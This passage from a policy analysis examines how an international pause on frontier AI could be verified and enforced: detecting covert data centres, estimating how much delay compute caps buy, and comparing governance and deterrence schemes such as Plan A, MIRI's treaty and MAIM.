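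The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two known sites with the companies' announcements or permits. In April 2025, the builder of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines where the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

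In both cases the analysts already had an address. The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Images are most useful during construction, when large areas of ground change and the foundations may show where the racks will go. They are therefore better for catching a government that builds a new secret site than one that puts chips in an existing building. Clouds can also block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars.

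Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a test of Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is only one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. The table shows what is visible at each size and how long a site of that size would need for a forbidden training run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

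| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling, seen from above | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | Very large installation, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | The same chillers as on a hotel or supermarket | 4 weeks | 80 years |
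| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

How well satellites work therefore depends on the compute limit being enforced. Inspectors would mostly be looking for very large sites under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, but under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP they would also have to find sites that look like the back of a supermarket. If someone is trying to hide the building, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed.

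### Electricity, exhaust and heat

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to utility records could look for that pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, but American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, which shows that lists of such facilities can be compiled. The method does not work for small sites, because a load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out from those of millions of ordinary businesses.

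Obtaining utility records also requires the suspected country's cooperation, and the records leave out sites that generate their own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. A state could probably power a large covert project without using the public grid.

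Gas-fired generators give off nitrogen oxides, which some satellites can measure. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA instrument detected the exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the largest operating data centre in the United States. In July 2026 the site had about 770,000 GPUs and a computing load of nearly a gigawatt. Each pixel in the data covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the instrument can help find an unexplained power plant but doesn't show what the electricity is for. It covers only North America, so it can't be used to search China. Nobody has shown that the method works for a plant a hundredth of the size.

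Thermal cameras may help show which buildings are in use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take heat images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises such images as proof that a data hall has started operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. But Satellite Vu sells the images, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

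Sensors on the ground can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground. Inspectors have to place the sensors near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Intercepting communications may reveal little, since most of the data traffic in training stays inside the cluster.

### People who know

Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, but treat satellite images only as a supplement. These three layers need little new technology, and they can find a site of any size if somebody who knows about it talks.

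*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator, the SEC, does. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The SEC programme is good evidence that money persuades people to report companies, but weaker evidence that it would persuade employees of a secret state project, who risk much more than their careers. There may also be no fines to fund the rewards, so an agreement would probably need its own reward fund.

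The number of people involved makes a large difference. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report that year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 = 0.92

With 50 people, the chance of finding a site through informants is only 22%. Small sites are therefore harder to find through informants as well as by satellite. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

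Inspectors could also interview officials and researchers who would probably know about a covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends studying lie detection and having world leaders declare publicly that joining such a project is a serious offence, even under orders. But Baker and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the people involved could lie.

Project documents can sometimes reveal planned data centres without an informant. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation that used such documents to identify 39 planned data centres in western China. Their owners planned to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China, though the documents did not show how they would get them. The sites would have about 3,000 chips each on average, too few for satellites to find reliably. However, these owners were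 not hiding their plans, and the owners of a covert project presumably would.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how small a site they could find by combining all these methods. The agencies' evidence may also be hard for other countries to check. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to visit a suspected site.

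### How much China could hide

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute all these methods would miss. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before making a deal with the United States, that China hides them competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A competently. It gives an 80% chance that the compute China could hold at the start of the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total. The 1.5% of missing chips in *Introducing Plan A* is slightly above this range.

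The scenario expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range covers roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the version of the story that includes a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

10^27 ÷ (500,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or 58 days

A quarter of one per cent of the world's chips could therefore exceed Aguirre's cap in about two months. If each chip used as much power as an H100, together they would draw about 650 megawatts. A single site of that size would be among the largest data centres of 2026 and very hard to hide. Spreading the chips across several sites would make each one less visible, but training would be slower and more people would know about it.

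Past smuggling suggests that the range could be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China about 1.5% to 8% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. That happened over several years of weak enforcement, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes one year of much stronger enforcement. But an agreement would begin with whatever chips smugglers had already moved, and American officials don't know where most of those are. The project's team also disagreed among themselves while working on the estimate, and say they remain very uncertain about it.

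### Why a hidden project might fall behind

The scenario treats a covert project as less worrying than its size might suggest, on the view that progress in AI depends heavily on compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development. Legal developers would therefore have 200 times as much compute as a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, and their hardware lead would grow as new chips went only to monitored sites.

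In the scenario, the pause begins in early 2030, when the leading developers are about a year from superintelligence, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. One reader doubted that a year's work would take more than ten years, especially when Plan A makes AI research public. One of the writers replied that the project would have far less compute, and that Plan A deliberately relies on bigger training runs instead of better algorithms so that less useful knowledge reaches such projects.

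A covert project that takes 14 years to do one year's work is moving at about 7% of the normal speed, with 0.5% of the compute. The estimate therefore already assumes that the project makes much more progress per chip than the legal developers do. Whether 7% is right depends on how much progress comes from ideas, which spread more easily than hardware.

Another reader worried that a covert project might not need a large share of the world's compute if someone discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of a covert project's compute, before allowing for the chance of detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By the reader's figures, that would match the processing power of well over a million human brains.

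Plan A begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming. One of its writers says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point, because the hidden chips could then run AI systems that speed up research. Covert projects would also be more worrying if the deal dismantled the legal AI industry, because they would then have no competition.

The writers also think other countries would very likely discover a project of this size, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and AI-assisted inspections would make everyone confident that no such project existed. The 2040 prediction is probably the most speculative part of their case, since it depends on lie detectors working on people trained by a state to deceive.

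### Chips that China makes for itself

Records from Nvidia and TSMC don't cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. The United States can limit the number of these chips only indirectly, by restricting the machines and memory that China needs to make them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and would need about a year to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

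Epoch tracked the construction with satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Coloured streaks in a June 2025 image showed that some cooling fans on the first AI building were turning, which Epoch took as a sign that the building was operating. Two more buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch's capacity estimates depend partly on assumptions about which Huawei chips are inside and how full the racks are.

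Chinese chips are also easier to detect because they use more power for the same work. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a system of H100s needs about 1.3.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives

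11 × 9 = 99

so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11%.

For the next few years, imports could add far more to China's computing power than its own factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

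However, even 1% of Nvidia's output could supply a covert project. If Nvidia made 50 million H100-equivalents in 2028, a figure consistent with the world stock in Plan A, Huawei would make about 500,000. That is as many as the hidden project in the scenario has, and no foreign supplier would have a record of them. The United States could learn where they went only if China admitted inspectors to its chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a plant able to make leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, so inspectors would know which factories to visit.

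## Estimating how much time is gained

Whether a developer is hiding a few chips or obeying a legal cap, it can make up for missing hardware with better methods. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on how quickly people find those methods. Researchers combine hardware and methods in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much physical compute to train an equally capable model. Better methods therefore make up for an *R*-fold cut in compute after log2(*R*) doublings of efficiency. For a developer that had been training with 10^27 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would be a thousandfold cut, which takes about ten doublings to offset:

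10 × 8 months = 80 months, or 6.7 years

10 × 4 months = 40 months, or 3.3 years

Making the cap ten times lower would add only one or two years, so the time gained depends more on the speed of algorithmic progress than on the exact level of the cap.

This simple sum gives the time developers need to get back to where they were when the cap began. AGI presumably takes more than that, and without the cap they would also have had more chips every year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, or two doublings. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in *T* years, and efficiency doubles *a* times a year, then

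delay = (2T + log2 R) ÷ a

The 2T term is the growth in hardware that developers miss, and log2 *R* is the hardware they lose at the start. They have to make up for both with better methods. If AGI was three years away, a thousandfold cut in compute would delay it by (6 + 10) ÷ 1.5 = 10.7 years if the efficiency of methods doubled every eight months, or by 5.3 years if it doubled every four. Freezing compute without cutting it would delay AGI by four years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

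### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. It is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated a slightly faster rate from the length of software tasks AI can complete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running finished models became three times as efficient each year, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition.

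Estimates that focus on recent models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about ninefold a year for frontier models, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold for all training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures.

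| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to double | How long a thousandfold cut lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 7.0 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 5.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2 to 2.9 months | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

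The last column uses the simple sum. Epoch AI is 80% confident that the true rate is between 2× and 50× a year, so the same cut could last anywhere from ten years to less than two. The rate is hard to estimate partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and some tune their models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers rely on.

MIRI's figures are so high partly because, unlike the others, they measure how little compute a developer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. Such a developer can, for example, train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Nobody can copy AGI before it exists, so the other rates are a better guide to when the first AGI would arrive under a cap. MIRI's rate would matter more afterwards, because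 it indicates how soon people with small clusters could build their own.

Some methods also work much better at large scale. In small experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. For very small training runs, a decade of better algorithms may have helped less than a decade of better chips. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a cap would take away some of the efficiency developers already have, and the delay would be longer than the formula predicts. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's ceiling, so this is a long extrapolation.

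### Fewer chips, more researchers

The formula also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old pace after the chips are gone. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model predicted that AI able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggested. They tested one of the model's assumptions on two families of language models and call the evidence limited.

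A second version of their model includes human researchers, and it shows how much depends on who does the research. Suppose compute stays frozen and research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have. With the values they use, efficiency would eventually grow at a rate of

0.95 × 0.67 × ln(1.6) = 0.30 per year

or 1.35-fold a year. A thousandfold cut would then last about 23 years. If AI systems instead made the research workforce effectively ten times larger every year, the same calculation gives 4.3-fold a year and less than five years. These are long-run rates, and efficiency would take a while to settle down to them.

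Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. Better data may therefore keep efficiency rising even where chips are scarce.

Automated research could shorten the delay much further. If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress might accelerate without any new chips. That would happen if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article, gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset a thousandfold cut in computing power in about seven months.

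There are reasons to expect slower progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of virtual researchers would be limited by how well they could divide and recombine their work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it plausible that AI will speed up benchmark progress before it produces major breakthroughs. MIRI's treaty would let people keep running existing models, so it relies on its research ban to stop those models from doing AI research.

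### Subtracting the time to build the controls

Compute keeps growing while engineers build the controls. If building them takes *L* years, *T* in the formula becomes *T* − *L*, and if AGI arrives before they are finished, the controls gain no time. The table assumes that the controls cut compute a thousandfold and that efficiency doubles every eight months. If efficiency doubled every four months instead, every figure in the table would halve.

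| Controls, and time until they work | AGI otherwise in 1 year | In 3 years | In 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and declared sites, 4 months | 7.6 years | 10.2 years | 24.9 years |
| Add-on devices, 2 years at best | None | 8.0 years | 22.7 years |
| New chips, 3.7 years at best | None | None | 20.4 years |
| New chips, 7.9 years at worst | None | None | 14.8 years |

One year roughly matches Legg's forecast, three years is the end of Hassabis's range, and 14 years is Erdil's median for full automation. The four-month figure is the deadline in MIRI's treaty for gathering chips into monitored sites, and it excludes the time needed to negotiate the treaty. Governments could start with inspectors and add better hardware later, which is the only sensible order if AGI may be close.

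The last column is probably too high, because compute is unlikely to grow fourfold a year until 2040. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow as projects take longer and investors wait to see returns. If compute only doubled each year, the 24.9 years would fall to about 16. AGI might also arrive later without any controls, but that delay would not count as time gained by the controls.

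All these figures assume that everyone capable of building AGI obeys the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

### Ten years, or thirty

Plan A's ten-year delay comes from the agreed ceiling on capabilities, not a shortage of chips, so it lasts only as long as the agreement does. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the scenario's writers give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

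One contributor to *AI 2040*, who would make compute scarce but not restrict research, thinks that scarcity could often buy 15 to 30 years by itself. If AGI were three years away and compute were cut a thousandfold, developers would need 16 doublings of efficiency to reach it. Each doubling would have to take 11 to 23 months to fill 15 to 30 years, much longer than measured doubling times. The estimate therefore depends on scarce compute also slowing research, which is possible if research relies on compute as heavily as Whitfill and colleagues assume. It would not hold if efficiency kept improving at Epoch AI's best-guess rate.

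### Published research

The reader who wanted to confine advanced AI research to people with security clearances feared that open research would undo any hardware limit. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks by two-thirds each year. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

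The reader also wanted penalties for spreading new methods, and cited American secrecy rules for radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such restrictions can last. Most advances in AI spread because researchers shared them freely, as Google did when it published the transformer.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher, replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators would steer companies towards methods that are hard to transfer, such as those that work only with a lot of compute or are tailored to particular hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, saw some benefit in restricting publication but worried that this would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. He was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them and could limit the harm.

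Openness alone probably won't slow research much, since scientists like to publish and companies can profit from being first. Another of the scenario's writers has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. One critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Even halving the rate would be valuable, because in the simple calculation it gains as much time as a second thousandfold cut in compute.

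A sudden breakthrough could defeat either policy, but a reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that such breakthroughs have been rare. That is more reassuring for a pause of a few years than for one that lasts decades.

### Stockpiled chips and a sudden collapse

Tom Davidson calls the chips that pile up during a pause "dry tinder". By Forethought's figures, the world's compute under Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) about five times as fast:

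collapse in 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast

collapse in 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A reader of Forethought's post replied that more chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to give a result. The estimate of less than a day is therefore hard to believe, but a much faster explosion would be dangerous even if it took months.

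Governments would forbid the use of published algorithms they considered too dangerous, so unused methods would also accumulate. A government that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once.

Plan A would let each side destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with this, since it would lose its own data centres in return and, eventually, much of an economy built on AI and robots. He would start by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it much harder to scrap chips that everyone had come to depend on. The drawback is that better software, unlike chips, can leak to covert projects.

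*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long an agreement to pause AI development stays worthwhile. A country that pauses can safely wait only if it has time to respond when its rival cheats. More compute lets the rival catch up faster, so inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheats at the start of the agreement, but less than six months if it cheats two years in. Cooperation stops being worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months.

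Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts is supposed to last five years. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but in Plan A's scenario it grows only 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year by the time of the pause, so the time gained would run out more slowly than under Gan's assumption. The figures are illustrative, but they support Davidson's case for limiting hardware growth as well as hardware use.

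How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, stockpiling chips could create a new danger.

### What the time is for, and what it costs

Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as using its decade to solve alignment and spread the power and benefits of AI widely. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Yudkowsky hopes to enhance human intelligence, which would take longer still. One of the scenario's writers thought it would take at least 40 years to raise the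 intelligence of most people.

Gan's model uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development continues at full speed, and assumes that a one-year pause would cut this to 40%. This would require a year of safety research to reduce the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, and nobody has measured whether it does. In the same model, quadrupling safety research's share of compute makes the research only 1.5 times as fast, so extra years would help more than extra chips.

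Monitoring would cost little directly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the first hardware would cost several billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The greater loss would come from delaying medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, and some people would die who would otherwise have lived. Existing AI would offset some of this loss. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. MIRI's treaty would also allow specialised medical AI, but it would give up much more than Plan A, under which the economy grows very fast throughout.

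A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. At a discount rate of 5% a year, benefits that arrive ten years late are worth 61% of what they would be worth now. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy all of them:

| | Without delay | With a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 75% to 40% | 0.25 | 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.37 |
| Risk falls from 10% to 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.61 = 0.58 |

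The delay is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The calculation leaves out the growth that would continue during the delay and the lives and wealth a catastrophe would destroy, both of which favour waiting. Someone who thinks the risk is low, or that the extra years would do little to reduce it, could still reasonably decide ten years is too long.

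## Deciding who holds the controls

Whoever runs a pause decides which training runs to allow, whether a suspicious reading is a violation, whose chips to shut down, and when to end the pause. One state could make these decisions through its export laws. The United States and China could instead agree on limits and leave enforcement to their own regulators, or states could set up an international agency. Engineers could also build the rules into hardware, so that no single authority enforces them.

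| | Export law of one state | US-China deal with national regulators (Plan A) | International agency (MIRI's treaty) | Rules in hardware (flexHEGs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop chips | The exporting state can refuse new ones | Each government at home, and each can halt the other's new chips | The agency can order a training run to pause | Nobody decides case by case; the chips block forbidden work |
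| Who has a veto | Nobody abroad | In practice, both governments | The US and China | Any group big enough to withhold the required signatures |
| How to appeal an error | To that state's officials, or through diplomacy | Talks between regulators, then between leaders | A dispute process, before others take protective action | Persuade the signatories to change the rules |
| If a government changes or leaves | The next administration can rewrite the rules | The rival can destroy data centres built since the deal | A state outside the treaty may not run large AI clusters | Chips stop when their updates lapse |

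### One state acting alone

The United States already has the laws and officials it needs, and it can move fast. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agree (Newsday, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the government allowed the re-release of one of them, Claude Fable, only after Anthropic promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism.

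Companies can't easily tell what standard they have to meet because the vetting framework is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Companies would find it hard to appeal against a secret standard, and foreign governments would find it even harder to trust one.

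One state can also loosen its rules as quickly as it tightened them. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips. A delay that depends on one administration may last only until the next election or the next successful lobbying campaign by a chip company.

### Two governments, two vetoes

Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and can see everyone's research. The scenario illustrates how they might settle a disagreement. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after deployment. Chinese regulators think it is fine. American regulators want to ban it, partly because testing a model before release is of little use if the model keeps gaining abilities afterwards. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts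 it too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, argues that this is only half a deal. Agreements normally have a procedure for settling such contests, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system tries to provide. Governments would want to know the procedure before giving a rival the power to cripple their economies. The critic suspects that no procedure would suit both sides, since two members can deadlock and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

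One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The writer also thought that open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the current situation even if governments had to work out each decision case by case. That may be true once a deal exists, but the missing procedure still gives governments a reason not to sign. The critic also doubts that China would feel it needed a deal, because China trails by perhaps eight months in AI and leads in many other industries. The writer conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but noted that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

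### An agency under two governments

MIRI's treaty creates an agency, the Coalition Technical Body, under a council that makes decisions by consensus and in which the United States and China each have a veto. The council appoints the agency's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and the council's members pay the agency's regular budget.

If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can change the FLOP limits, the cluster threshold or the research rules immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This protects both governments from restrictions they never accepted, but a deadlock would leave the old limits in place while the technology moved on. Suppose the research ban failed and methods became three times as efficient every year. After four years of deadlock, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would be worth

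3^4 × 10^24 = 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP

with the original methods, or nearly four times the training of GPT-4.

The council also approves challenge inspections. If approval requires consensus, either government could block an inspection of itself, much as Russia used its UN Security Council veto to shield Syria over chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues partly guard against this by also having both governments verify compliance independently.

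Under their draft, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, members must assume it was trying to build superintelligence. This avoids an argument about motives that they could probably never settle, but an honest mistake would look like the worst offence, so a fair dispute process would matter a great deal.

Other states could join the council's discussions by invitation, and its two members could expand the council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues point to its position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

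Some advocates want a stronger agency that would run most of the leading compute itself, at a few secure sites that member states could also shut down. This would leave inspectors much less to search, but anyone who captured the agency would control most of the world's most capable AI.

### Rules without an enforcer

FlexHEGs, the guarded chips described earlier, would apply the agreed rules automatically, so no official could make an exception for a friend. Mistakes would also be slow to correct. If the chips wrongly blocked a hospital's lawful work, the hospital might have to persuade several governments to sign an update.

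The signatures also create vetoes. If four of five governments must sign each update, any two can block it. If chips stop working without a new update every three months, those two could eventually shut down every chip covered by the agreement. Designers could let chips keep running under the old rules when an update is blocked, but then a state could leave the agreement and keep using its chips.

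### From a question to a strike

Because most alarms will be false, the first response to a suspected violation should be cheap and easy to reverse. Stronger responses could follow in this order:

1. **Questions.** Inspectors ask the owner to explain a missing chip or a result that doesn't match. A broken part or lost paperwork need go no further.
2. **Inspection.** A team visits the site. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.
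3. **Loss of chip supply.** Other states stop selling chips to the violator and may add economic sanctions. This works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it has, and a large covert project could finish a forbidden training run without buying more.
4. **Disabling.** Whoever issues the operating licences refuses to renew them. Chips stop within days or weeks, depending on the licence, but hidden chips without such controls keep running.
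5. **Sabotage.** Rivals damage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles.

The middle steps have the least effect on the most dangerous offender, a state that already has enough hidden chips. Once inspectors have failed to find its project, few options remain that are stronger than sanctions but short of an attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their strategy around sabotage. Their term "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) is modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds. They might secretly spoil a training run or, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want states to make it more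 stable by announcing in advance which actions they would respond to and how.

MAIM needs no treaty, so it could work between states that would never sign one. But it delays AGI only if rivals are willing to act well before AGI exists, and they may not recognise when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can see it, but Plan A's critic compares judging an AI breakthrough to learning of a nuclear attack from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when miscalculation is more likely.

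James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still deter an attack on its territory, so it would have less reason to risk war by bombing a rival's data centre. Its threat to do so would also be less credible.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes the opposite, that the winner of the race gains supremacy and the loser forfeits its sovereignty. In that case, states will race even at a high risk of extinction, because they share that risk with everyone but only the winner gets the prize. This is a serious problem for appeals to shared danger but a smaller one for MAIM, because successful sabotage would take away the prize.

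### Data centres as hostages

Plan A tries to make such a threat less likely to start a war. Under its scheme of "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If China discovers that the United States has broken the deal, it stops the messages and destroys the American data centres without attacking American soil. The United States can do the same to China.

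Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation. Here, as Davidson points out, the same expectation discourages the punishment. China would also come out further behind if both sides lost their data centres. In Plan A's 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%, but both also keep older chips in storage that the other cannot destroy:

before the destruction: 20 ÷ 35 = 57% of the American total

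afterwards: 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

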